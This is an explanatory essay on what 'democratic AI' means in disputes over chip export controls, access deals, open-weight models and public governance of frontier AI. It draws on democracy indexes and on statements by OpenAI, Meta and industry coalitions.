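# What "democratic AI" means for compute access, deployment and governance of frontier models

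## What the phrase has meant, and the terms needed to follow the dispute

Companies, governments and researchers use "democratic AI" to describe several different aims for artificial intelligence. Some mean AI that democratic states build and control. Others mean AI that anyone can afford and use, or AI whose rules the public helps to write. These aims sometimes overlap and sometimes conflict. The differences matter because officials and executives now use the phrase to justify decisions about who receives advanced chips, who may use the strongest models, and who may refuse them.

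### Models, chips and permits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it with a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

That hardware is called compute, meaning the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Producing a single answer takes far less compute, but a service with millions of users still needs a great many chips. A country without them therefore cannot train its own frontier model, and it cannot serve someone else's to its whole population even if the developer hands over the weights.

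An export control is a rule that requires government permission before certain goods or technology go to certain countries or buyers. Chips suit this kind of rule better than software does because they are physical objects that officials can count, and because very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A government with authority over one of these steps can slow a buyer in a distant country. It can also grant permission in return for promises. This exchange is the basis of access deals, which give a state or its companies advanced chips, data-centre capacity or frontier models, usually with conditions on security, ownership or use.

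The leverage is limited because chips that have already left the country are hard to recall, buyers can rent computing power remotely, and developers keep producing smaller models that need less of it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, ran on consumer graphics cards.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers, weaken control further. The developer cannot afterwards withdraw the model or cut off a user who misuses it. Even a restricted release can have this result. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academics and others it approved case by case, and about a week later somebody leaked them to the public. A government that controls chips can therefore still limit, to some extent, how widely people run an open-weight model, but the developer no longer can.

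### Two roots of one phrase

In ordinary business English, "democratising" a technology means making it cheap and common. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 3D printers, which became much easier for the general public to buy, build and operate in the early 2010s. Democratisation in this sense doesn't require a vote, so an absolute monarchy could democratise AI by paying for every resident's subscription.

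Applied to government, "democratic" concerns how people gain, use and lose power. It includes free elections, a free press, courts and legislatures that can check the executive, and some chance for citizens to change a decision they dislike. OpenAI's 2025 definition of "democratic AI" draws mainly on this political sense, which becomes ambiguous when applied to a technology. It may describe the country where a model's owner is based or the way people decide what the model does. These can differ, because a country with excellent elections can leave every important decision about AI to a handful of company executives.

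An older argument joins the two roots. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) cites the historian Lewis Mumford, who in 1964 divided technologies into democratic ones, which spread access, agency and power, and authoritarian ones, which concentrate power in a few hands. By Mumford's test, a low price alone doesn't make a technology democratic, because everyone can use a service that one firm still controls.

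### Four things that AI developers have meant

Seger and colleagues, most of them then at AI governance research institutes, looked at how AI companies used the word and distinguished four senses.

*Democratisation of use* means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. In an early example, Microsoft promised in 2016 to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". More people then benefit, including those who cannot easily reach a doctor or write a formal complaint. Developers also learn from wide use how their products fail, or how people abuse them, in settings they would not have thought to test.

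*Democratisation of development* means helping more people to design and build AI. The BigScience project is a clear example. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated it, and the French government funded it. Over the course of a year, more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Ways to help include sharing weights, granting computing time, running training courses, and providing tools that let people build models without writing code.

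*Democratisation of profits* means sharing the money made from AI widely. Seger and colleagues discuss taxation, a universal basic income and a proposal called the Windfall Clause. A firm that signed the clause would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year in which they exceeded a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. A distributor would then choose which projects to fund. The proposal's weakness is that firms don't have to sign.

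*Democratisation of governance* means giving more of the affected people influence over how others use, develop and share AI. Meta, for example, ran national and transnational pilots of public deliberation, then a near-global one. In fuller versions of this method, organisers choose a representative sample of the population by lot, give its members time and access to experts, and ask them for a recommendation. Elections, legislation and public hearings also count as democratisation of governance. The later Democracy Levels framework is a way to grade how far an organisation has democratised its governance.

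The senses can conflict, most plainly when a developer wants to publish the weights of a powerful model and a representative public body, after hearing the evidence, prefers to keep it closed. Following the public body's preference supports the democratisation of governance but blocks the democratisation of development, because outside researchers and small firms need the weights for much of their work. Publishing the weights does the opposite. Seger and colleagues describe a case where restriction looks sensible. Pharmaceutical researchers, a fairly small group, gain most from an AI tool for drug discovery, but others could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. If only a few licensed users could run the tool, everyone could still receive the medicines.

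When this happens, Seger and colleagues argue, governance should take precedence. More use, more developers and a wider spread of profits can each do good or harm, and in their view each is desirable only so far as it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, which a democratic process is the way to find out. As an example of overlooking this, they cite Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He argued that his firm should publish its models because the most powerful technology in the world should not be left to a "centralised, unelected entity". But he did not address who should make so large a decision, and in that instance the firm made it.

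The argument persuasively explains where the word gets its moral force, but it is less useful in practice, for two reasons. First, frontier models affect people in many countries, while parliaments answer only to their own voters, and a global panel drawn by lot has no power unless a company or government chooses to obey it. Second, restriction may fail even after a public has chosen it. When Google researchers published a method for copying a subject's appearance into generated images but held back the code, one person reproduced it on Stable Diffusion in 11 days and released the result. Advocates of openness can fairly reply that a vote to restrict sometimes achieves little more than a delay.

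### What researchers mean when they write "democratization"

Seger and colleagues worked from statements by companies and their executives. Subramonian and colleagues studied how scientists use the word. They collected papers published before 24 November 2023 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and in the proceedings of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. They extracted the sentences containing the string "democra" and discarded irrelevant ones, such as names of organisations and examples from datasets, first with a list of terms and then by hand. That left 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

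Two of the researchers then coded the excerpts for themes and for the values each writer associated with democracy. They coded the first 300 separately, resolved their disagreements, and then coded the rest. "Democratization" was by far the most common theme, with 213 papers. Another 67 papers discussed things that democracy needs or benefits from, 58 discussed dangers to it such as misinformation, and 35 used the word for a mathematical technique, such as letting several programs vote on an answer.

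In the 213 papers, "democratization" mostly meant access, in the sense of easier use, lower cost, fewer barriers and less need for expertise. Papers that mentioned democracy in other contexts discussed decision-making, deliberation, debate and diversity. About 59% of the 213 papers did not state what would bring democratization about, and 75% did not state what it was for. When authors did name a cause, it was often a saving in computing power, money or time. The researchers checked these results by reading 30 of the papers in full, and found none in which the authors considered what exactly they were democratising or planned how to do it.

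The division into themes is reliable, since the two coders agreed almost perfectly on it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.973 for themes that the text states outright, where 1 is complete agreement). Agreement on the finer concepts was much lower, at 0.349. Subramonian and colleagues defend that figure by noting that coders had 110 concepts to choose from, but it still makes the counts of particular values less reliable than the main finding. Only one researcher coded the causes and goals. The sample also ends in 2023 and covers only technical authors, so it doesn't show what a trade ministry means by the same word. Both papers end with nearly the same advice, to write "access" when one means only access.

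### How two indexes rate governments

None of the four senses concerns which states hold the technology. Anyone who calls an agreement democratic because of its members needs an independent way to tell democracies from autocracies. Two yearly indexes are in common use for this.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute to its data, which cover over 600 attributes of government. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, together with the freedoms that make them meaningful, with the strength of checks on the executive, including courts, the legislature and the rule of law.

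A companion measure sorts countries into four classes. In a closed autocracy no multiparty elections decide who governs. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but without enough freedom or fairness. An electoral democracy holds free and fair ones with adequate freedom of expression and association, and a liberal democracy adds effective checks on the executive and protection of civil liberties. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give these values for the end of 2025:

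| State | Class | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank among 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Liberal democracy | 0.85 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy, near the upper boundary | 0.69 | 30 |
| United States | Electoral democracy, near the upper boundary | 0.57 | 51 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 105 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 155 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 167 |

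The American figure was 0.75 a year earlier, and the country lost its classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Commentators in the same report attribute the fall mostly to a loss of media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the president to account. The measures of election quality did not change. For Britain and the United States, the margin of error extends into the class above, so the table marks both as near the boundary. V-Dem's steering committee has endorsed the main indices but not the four classes, so the scores are safer for close comparisons.

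Freedom House, a pro-democracy research group in Washington, measures something slightly different, the political rights and civil liberties people have. Outside analysts score each country using local research, interviews and published material. Advisers and regional specialists then vet their conclusions, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). Political rights count for up to 40 points and civil liberties for up to 60, and the two totals together determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

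Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the United States Free, with 81 points, down from 84. The country gets full marks for its presidential and congressional elections, but two points out of four on whether elected leaders determine policy. This is the lowest US total since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). India is Partly Free with 62 points, according to The Wire's *India and the Global Democratic Backslide*. Norway has 99 and the UAE 18, according to *Finland Flourishes As Freedom Flounders In The ‘Land Of The Free’* (2026), a repost of a Visual Capitalist ranking.

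The two indexes put these four countries in the same order but draw the lines between categories in different places. The difference matters most for India, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy and Freedom House as partly free. An agreement between the United States and India is therefore a pact between democracies on some readings but not on others. The two Gulf monarchies are not democracies on any of these readings.

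### Four positions

Supporters of a US-led coalition think democratic states should build the leading AI systems and supply them to partners, so that other countries do not come to depend on authoritarian suppliers. Advocates of wide access think powerful AI does the most good, and concentrates power the least, when as many people as possible can use and adapt it. A more cautious group wants to keep advanced chips from authoritarian governments and have the strongest models tested before release. Proponents of public control want the people affected to have a real say in all of these choices, including whether to withhold a model.

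## The case for a US-led coalition against authoritarian AI

Supporters of a US-led coalition argue that a few suppliers will set the terms for other countries, because almost every country will run AI built elsewhere on chips designed elsewhere. Brookings (2026) gives this premise some support, finding that control of the full chain behind AI is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". Supporters add that an authoritarian government with the leading AI would use it to tighten its hold at home and threaten other countries. They conclude that democracies should build the best systems first and export them widely before a rival does. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, have made this case in several texts since 2024.

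### Altman's four steps

In a *Washington Post* op-ed on 25 July 2024, Altman described two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and open access to it, and another in which states or movements with different values use AI to entrench themselves. "There is no third option," he wrote, as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024). He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. He warned that if such governments got ahead, they could force companies in the United States and elsewhere to hand over user data, and could develop a new generation of cyberweapons.

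He then proposed four steps:

1. The coalition should adopt security measures strong enough to keep its lead.
2. It should build far more infrastructure, from data centres to power plants.
3. The United States should write a "commercial diplomacy policy", with rules on AI exports and foreign investment.
4. The world should find new ways to set norms for AI. One model he mentioned was ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

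The first two steps give the coalition something to export, and the third determines who receives it. Only the fourth gives other countries a say, and Altman treated it briefly. He acknowledged that finding the right decision-making body was important, but said the "bottom line" was that the United States leads because its political system left companies and academics free to innovate. He thus presented democracy as a cause of technical success as well as a reason to want it. That argument is weak on its own, because Altman also warned that authoritarian governments might overtake the United States through spending.

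Early critics thought the list served the industry. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that the government should trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) that the agenda asked for public money and contained no concrete safety proposals. The wording of the first step partly supports these critics, because its purpose is to protect the coalition's lead rather than to protect people from the coalition's own systems.

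### Sorting countries into tiers

OpenAI detailed the third step on 13 March 2025, when Lehane (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on an AI action plan. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers, move many more countries into the top one, and abolish the national caps on computing power in that tier.

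He explained the plan in sales terms. The "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies. The "serviceable addressable market" was the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails", and the US government's task was to help as many of them as possible commit.

| Tier | Countries | Access | Conditions Lehane suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | American allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a low risk of passing chips on | Advanced chips, with no national cap | No Huawei chips; no work for the armed forces or spies of Tier III states; owners with headquarters in Tier I; tight security for model weights and staff |
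| II | Countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other US technology reach Tier III | Advanced chips for buyers that meet the Tier I security rules | Extra corporate controls, and technical protections against diversion |
| III | China, a few states aligned with it, and any other country under a US arms embargo | No advanced chips and no "democratic AI systems" | None; these countries could not qualify |

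No tier requires a country to hold elections. Lehane reserved Tier II for countries that had failed to stop chips from leaking, so a monarchy that had prevented leaks would fall outside both Tier II and Tier III. It could enter Tier I by committing to use AI "in ways that promote more freedoms" for its citizens, but he named no index or inspector to check that commitment. One suggested condition does touch on repression. It would bar the use of Tier I data centres for the military or intelligence missions of "human rights violators", but he did not say who would identify them.

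The test is loose for a strategic reason. Lehane wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American systems, and a strict test would send customers to China. A coalition that admitted only V-Dem's liberal democracies would now exclude India, Britain and the United States. But if countries can join through good export compliance and a promise, the group is closer to a bloc of trusted customers than to an alliance of democracies.

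*OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that by 12 May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the diffusion rule, the legal basis for the tiers, after industry opposition. Lehane's other idea for organising the coalition, a "Compact for AI", didn't depend on the rule. Under the compact, allies would ease each other's access to capital and supply chains and agree on common standards for guarding data centres. It could grow into a global network to compete with China's infrastructure alliances.

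### The 2025 definition

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme within Stargate, its American data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) offered governments help with building data centres in their own countries, a version of ChatGPT adapted to the national language and culture, security controls that would improve as the models did, and a start-up fund financed with local and OpenAI money. In return, partners would invest in expanding Stargate. The company wanted ten projects in the first phase and promised to pursue them "in coordination with the US government".

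In the launch announcement, OpenAI also defined AI as democratic when the way people build, use and deploy it "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples of such principles, and elsewhere in the announcement it called respect for democratic processes and human rights critical. The examples do not include elections, independent courts or a free press, which account for much of the V-Dem and Freedom House ratings. OpenAI also did not say what would violate the principles.

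The first example is "the freedom for people to choose how they work with and direct AI". Any refusal by ChatGPT would violate a literal reading of this principle. Lehane's version from March is more workable because it grants the freedom in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards" that keep AI safe. Under that version, ChatGPT could refuse to help someone make a weapon without violating the principle. A national ChatGPT would clearly violate it by refusing questions about the ruling family or the country's prisons that the ordinary version answers. Cases are harder to judge when a government asks for a restriction and describes it as local culture. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained whether local values are defined by the government that asks for the changes or by the company and the US officials who approve them.

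OpenAI's second example is "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Every government uses information to govern, and a tax office that catches fraud with AI has gained some control. Identifying a breach therefore requires a line between administration and domination, which OpenAI did not draw in 2025. It came closer in July 2026, when it published principles for its national security partnerships alongside *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In these principles, OpenAI refuses to support "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of a state's own population. It also rules out inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage people, retaliating against them for the lawful exercise of their rights, and fabricating evidence.

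That list makes it possible to identify a breach, such as a police force using a model to search private messages for critics of the government and then detaining them. But where the law itself punishes criticism, an official can claim that the critic was exercising no lawful right. OpenAI also accepts that it may have limited sight of highly sensitive deployments, so it might never learn of the abuse. And because the rules are for security and police work, they may not cover a ministry of education that receives ChatGPT under OpenAI for Countries.

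The last example is "a free market that ensures free competition". An exclusive contract that stopped a partner from buying rival models would violate it, and so would a law that made one company's chatbot compulsory. OpenAI's programme is in tension with the principle. In March Lehane asked Washington to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei's chips. He could defend the bans on security grounds, or as a response to subsidy, since he described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-subsidised. But the day after the launch Altman told a Senate committee that "the entire US stack", from chips to applications, should reach as much of the world as possible. Hendrix quoted the testimony as evidence that the firms were betting on a two-way contest between the United States and China. Competition among American firms alone would satisfy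 Altman's aim, so a partner that used its new data centre to build a domestic rival to ChatGPT would be a better test of the principle.

In March, Lehane's principle against the abuse of AI also covered governments that use it "to threaten or coerce other states". The May definition leaves out that clause, which partners have reason to care about, as the objections below show.

### Why partners pay for American data centres

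Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short paper on security that listed three aims for the programme: to extend OpenAI's technology leadership, to build a broad coalition around "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The third aim helps explain the investment condition, because each strong data centre abroad narrows America's lead unless the partner's money also expands data centres in America.

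Lehane had given a second reason in March. He wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States moved slowly. On this reasoning, a partner's investment strengthens the coalition and also keeps that money from its rival. But the condition makes joining more expensive, since a partner pays towards infrastructure in two countries. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, asked whether interested governments could afford the first part, let alone both.

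OpenAI calls close partnership with the US government "the best way to advance democratic AI". The practical reason is that Washington controls exports. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* explained that the company would work with the government to determine where it could deploy its technology. OpenAI would need official approval for many projects whatever it thought of the administration.

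The company gave a principled reason in its July 2026 document, arguing that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than unaccountable regimes or "a small group of private actors," and that the United States is the jurisdiction whose laws and courts bind OpenAI. This is a serious answer to people who would rather see the company impose its own foreign policy. But it doesn't fully cover OpenAI for Countries, because the institutions in question answer to American voters. Norwegians and Indians cannot vote out the American officials who approve projects in their countries. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* (2025) called it "problematic" that Washington would in effect approve another country's "sovereign" AI.

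OpenAI appealed to Europe in June 2025. In the foreword to OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), Lehane compared the task to the way the United States and Europe had built a financial system together, which he credited with spreading democratic values. He urged the European Union to be ambitious with its planned gigafactories, which are very large AI computing centres.

The ideas after the foreword are almost entirely about the United States. OpenAI suggested an American AI Leadership Reserve, under which the country would sign long-term contracts for computing power, much like its strategic oil reserve. It also wanted special economic zones with faster permits for power plants and transmission lines. Communities near Stargate sites might receive a share of the profits through local trusts, like the fund that pays Alaskans from oil revenue. This is a small instance of what Seger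 and colleagues call the democratisation of profits, but OpenAI offered it only to American towns, while partner countries get the start-up funds. The document also states the goal most plainly, that AI around the world should rest "on American rather than PRC technology".

### Why the supplier might matter

The argument assumes that a country's choice of AI supplier affects its politics. Altman has said that a technology carries values with it, so spreading a democratic version abroad is itself a security measure, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*. Lehane made the case against Chinese models in his March submission, writing that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to comply with official demands for user data and that the Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. He expected Beijing to press the models on countries that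 wanted its infrastructure money, as he said it had done with Huawei's equipment.

In *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin extends the worry beyond individual models. A country that adopts Chinese AI may also take on Chinese cloud services, digital identity systems, payment systems and staff training, eventually giving Beijing lasting leverage over its government. He cites Indonesia, which traditionally stays neutral between the US and China but quickly endorsed China's new international AI initiative. Its largest e-commerce platforms already have heavy Chinese investment.

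The danger to user data applies to DeepSeek's own service, but not to a copy of the model that a ministry runs on its own machines. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* reports that many governments in the Middle East and Asia have used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen this way. Their data rules had kept them from using American services hosted abroad. Running a model locally would not remove a hidden flaw in its weights, so the risk of manipulation remains, though Lehane described it as something China could do and cited no case.

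Cronin's point about dependence is the most persuasive, but it applies to any dominant supplier. China uses this argument in its pitch to developing countries, offering them open models and control over their own infrastructure. IAPP's *A view from DC* doubted that offer too, because a country that adopts the models also adapts to the designs and hardware that suit them. The coalition's advocates also claim that American AI makes a buyer's politics freer, but they mostly assert this without evidence.

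### Objections and replies

Altman's claim that there is "no third option" has drawn opposition from people who study the countries between the two powers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) examined India and the United Arab Emirates and concluded that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most nations, but that they can aim for "managed interdependence" rather than settle for dependence on either power. A coalition supporter could answer that interdependence still means buying from somebody, and that the UAE's strategy includes an OpenAI data centre. These views can both be true, because frontier AI may come from two countries while buyers still choose how much to take from each and on what terms.

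The objection about American democracy is harder to answer. V-Dem's score for the United States fell sharply during 2025, and Hendrix asked that May whether partnership with Washington could advance democratic AI while American democracy faltered. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, treated the question as one about power in the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant or subpoena can compel US firms to produce data they store in other countries, which undercuts the promise of data sovereignty. She also listed cases in which access had already been used to put pressure on others. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after US sanctions, and Ukraine lost satellite images from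 an American company while Washington was pressing it to negotiate. The ability to switch off other countries' AI would give a government far more leverage.

The fear became more concrete in June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, and the company responded by turning them off for everyone, Sherwood News reported.

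OpenAI has mostly replied by warning about the alternative. In its July 2026 principles, it argued that if the United States and its allies go without advanced AI while authoritarian states obtain it, the global balance could shift against human rights and the rule of law. It added that it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership after sustained conflict with its principles. In August, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, it said that overseeing the government was a job for elected officials and public institutions, and that it would support them with its technology.

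The comparison is a fair reason to prefer an American supplier to a Chinese one, since V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy. But the replies don't deal with an order from Washington to cut off a partner that has done nothing wrong. Such an order would violate Lehane's March 2025 clause against using AI to threaten or coerce other states if the clause applied to the United States, and OpenAI has not proposed a way to enforce it there. For now a partner has to protect itself, for example by keeping a second supplier or an open-weight model in reserve.

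Critics also see a sales campaign. Schaake wrote that investors had grown wary of Stargate and that foreign governments offered new revenue. In Goldman's *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world*, Pierre-Carl Langlais, co-founder of the French AI laboratory Pleias, compared OpenAI's strategy to the way cloud companies use free credits to win customers who then can't leave. Lehane's references to addressable markets are consistent with the critics' view.

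OpenAI's defenders can reply that a coalition that wants its technology in most of the world needs a seller, and that a company that profits from each new country has a reason to reach it before a Chinese competitor does. The Next Web noted that Anthropic's case for scarcer chips also suits its business, so a commercial motive can't decide between the two positions. A more useful question is which paying customers the principles would make OpenAI turn away. The 2025 texts exclude China, its allies and countries under a US arms embargo, and Lehane supported continuing strict controls on them.

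The first partner OpenAI announced was the UAE, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. Valentin Weber, who studies the spread of Chinese technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told Computer Weekly that growing American involvement would "dent adoption of Chinese technology" there, but that the Chinese AI already in the country's surveillance systems would stay for some time. In July 2026, OpenAI conceded that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It wrote that strategic alignment may count in those cases, but that rights and oversight should also be considered.

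## The case for putting powerful AI in as many hands as possible

Advocates of wide access would rather not trust any small group with the strongest AI, including the coalition's governments and companies. They argue that powerful AI multiplies what its holder can do in business, politics and war. If only a few people have it, everyone else loses the means to resist them, even if those few started with good intentions. Wide distribution would prevent this, because each person's new abilities would offset other people's and nobody could dominate. They therefore see wide distribution as a safeguard against abuse as well as a fair way to share the benefits.

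Altman, Lehane and Meta founder and head Mark Zuckerberg each defended a version of this argument in 2026, but they disagree about what access can achieve on its own.

### Altman: access and democratic decisions

On 26 April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way. He preferred the second and set OpenAI the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

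His first principle, "Democratization", is that everyone should have access to AI and that key decisions about it should be made "via democratic processes and with egalitarian principles, and not just made by AI labs". In Seger and colleagues' terms, he promised to democratise both use and governance. Democratising governance is necessary too because a person with a ChatGPT account has no say in what the model refuses, what it costs or when OpenAI replaces it.

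The two parts can conflict, since a legislature might vote to keep the strongest model from the public. Altman did not say which part would then prevail, and he named no body, procedure or decision that OpenAI would hand over. His fifth principle also makes the promise of access conditional. OpenAI might one day have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and Altman promised only to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. In July he was a little more specific. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he wanted government, instead of any one company, to control the tools for slowing AI development and decide whether to use them. That would cover an emergency, but OpenAI would still set prices and decide what to refuse.

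### Lehane: the printing press

At a summit in New Delhi in February, Lehane had drawn a sharper contrast between a "democratic vision" of AI and a "dark, doomer" philosophy that would concentrate the technology in a few hands (Hindustan Times, *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*). He cited the printing press as evidence, saying that Europe's fragmented politics let knowledge spread, while imperial China censored what people could print and "stayed relatively static for the next 500 years."

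Historians would dispute that account of China, but the European half describes a real mechanism. Ideas survived because many people owned presses under many rulers, and a ban in one city did not bind printers in the next. ChatGPT reproduces only part of this, because millions of people can use it but OpenAI owns it. The analogy therefore supports open-weight models better than it supports the product Lehane was selling.

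He also gave governments a larger role than Altman did. He endorsed global rules and expected the national institutes that test frontier models to converge on a standard "among democratic countries", much as other countries had copied American aviation rules. His position combines wide access with the coalition he had proposed in 2025. He called India central to the democratic alternative, partly because so many people there use ChatGPT. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, a rating that does not depend on chatbot use.

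### Zuckerberg: a balance of power

Zuckerberg relied on access more heavily than either of them. *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, his *Wall Street Journal* op-ed of 28 July 2026, centred on who will have superintelligence. He asked whether a few institutions would keep it to themselves or it would become "a tool that empowers everyone" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He published the full argument on 10 August as Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

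Zuckerberg argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, more cases would be decided on their merits than now, when one side can often afford much better help. He applied the same reasoning to computer security. If only one person had the best hacking tool, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to harden every system. He rejected the alternative of a single benevolent AI because people's values conflict and no one system can serve all of them. He thought the most dangerous course was for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

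The courtroom is a favourable example for wide access because both sides follow the same rules in front of a judge. Attack and defence are less evenly matched elsewhere. A hacker needs to find only one hospital with outdated software, while defenders have to protect every hospital. A tool that helped someone design a pathogen would not also make other people immune to it.

Zuckerberg accepted part of this. For biological risks, he recommended controls on making and distributing dangerous materials, faster approval of cures, and a change of strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. For computer security, he wanted laboratories to give the government early versions of models still in training so that it could fix critical systems first. He also expected the defenders of society to have more computing power than criminals and, in some cases, more advanced models. His approach therefore distributes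 AI widely but keeps the state ahead of its citizens. That may be sensible in a country with strong courts, but in a closed autocracy it would give the secret police better models than the public has.

His reason for expecting defenders to win also weakens the courtroom example. He wrote that the same model produces more intelligence when it runs on more compute, and this applies to private citizens too. Meta plans free versions for billions of people and an auction for anyone who wants more compute, so a landlord who outbids a tenant would have the better AI lawyer. The tenant might still be much better off than today, when they have no lawyer at all. But the thought experiment assumed equality, and wide access gives people only a minimum.

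Zuckerberg made two promises that would limit Meta's control. The first is a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. If Meta builds it as he described, it would transfer real control to users. The second would give Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. This would be a check on Zuckerberg personally, but he controls the company, and the board does not represent its users.

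### The stronger claim for open weights

Some advocates think access to hosted models doesn't spread power, because the developer still controls them. The models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can read requests, refuse them, raise the price or close the account. Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* compares the developer to a landlord who can change the terms at any time. Their remedy is for people to hold their own copies of the weights.

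The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that users can lose access to models that someone else controls. The order took the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline around the world. One day later, the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.2, which performed within one percentage point of leading American models, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Stasenko wrote in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* that Europeans had believed for years that they only needed to use AI well and could leave others to build the layer underneath. She runs Pleias, which builds models, so she has a stake in the conclusion, but the interruption happened as she described.

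The industry made its case on 24 July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones, and while Washington was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies and organisations argued that open weights let universities, small firms and public bodies build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argued that customers can keep control of their data, adapt a model and avoid being locked into one provider, and that the resulting competition holds down prices and keeps the gains from collecting in a few hands.

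The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked the government to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

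OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that closed-model leaders would gain most from a crackdown. Both companies later signed, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

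Many signatories stood to gain from openness. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that more people running their own models means more customers for Nvidia's chips. Firms that build on other companies' models also pay less for them. The signatories defended distillation, training one model on another's answers, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of doing this in breach of OpenAI's terms, as *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* (Hindustan Times) noted. Commercial interests help explain why the text emphasizes customers, competition and American leadership and never uses the word "democratic". It contains little about citizens whose own government is the threat.

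Washington moved some way towards the signatories' position. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the administration's voluntary reviews of advanced models would leave out cheaper open ones. In November a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

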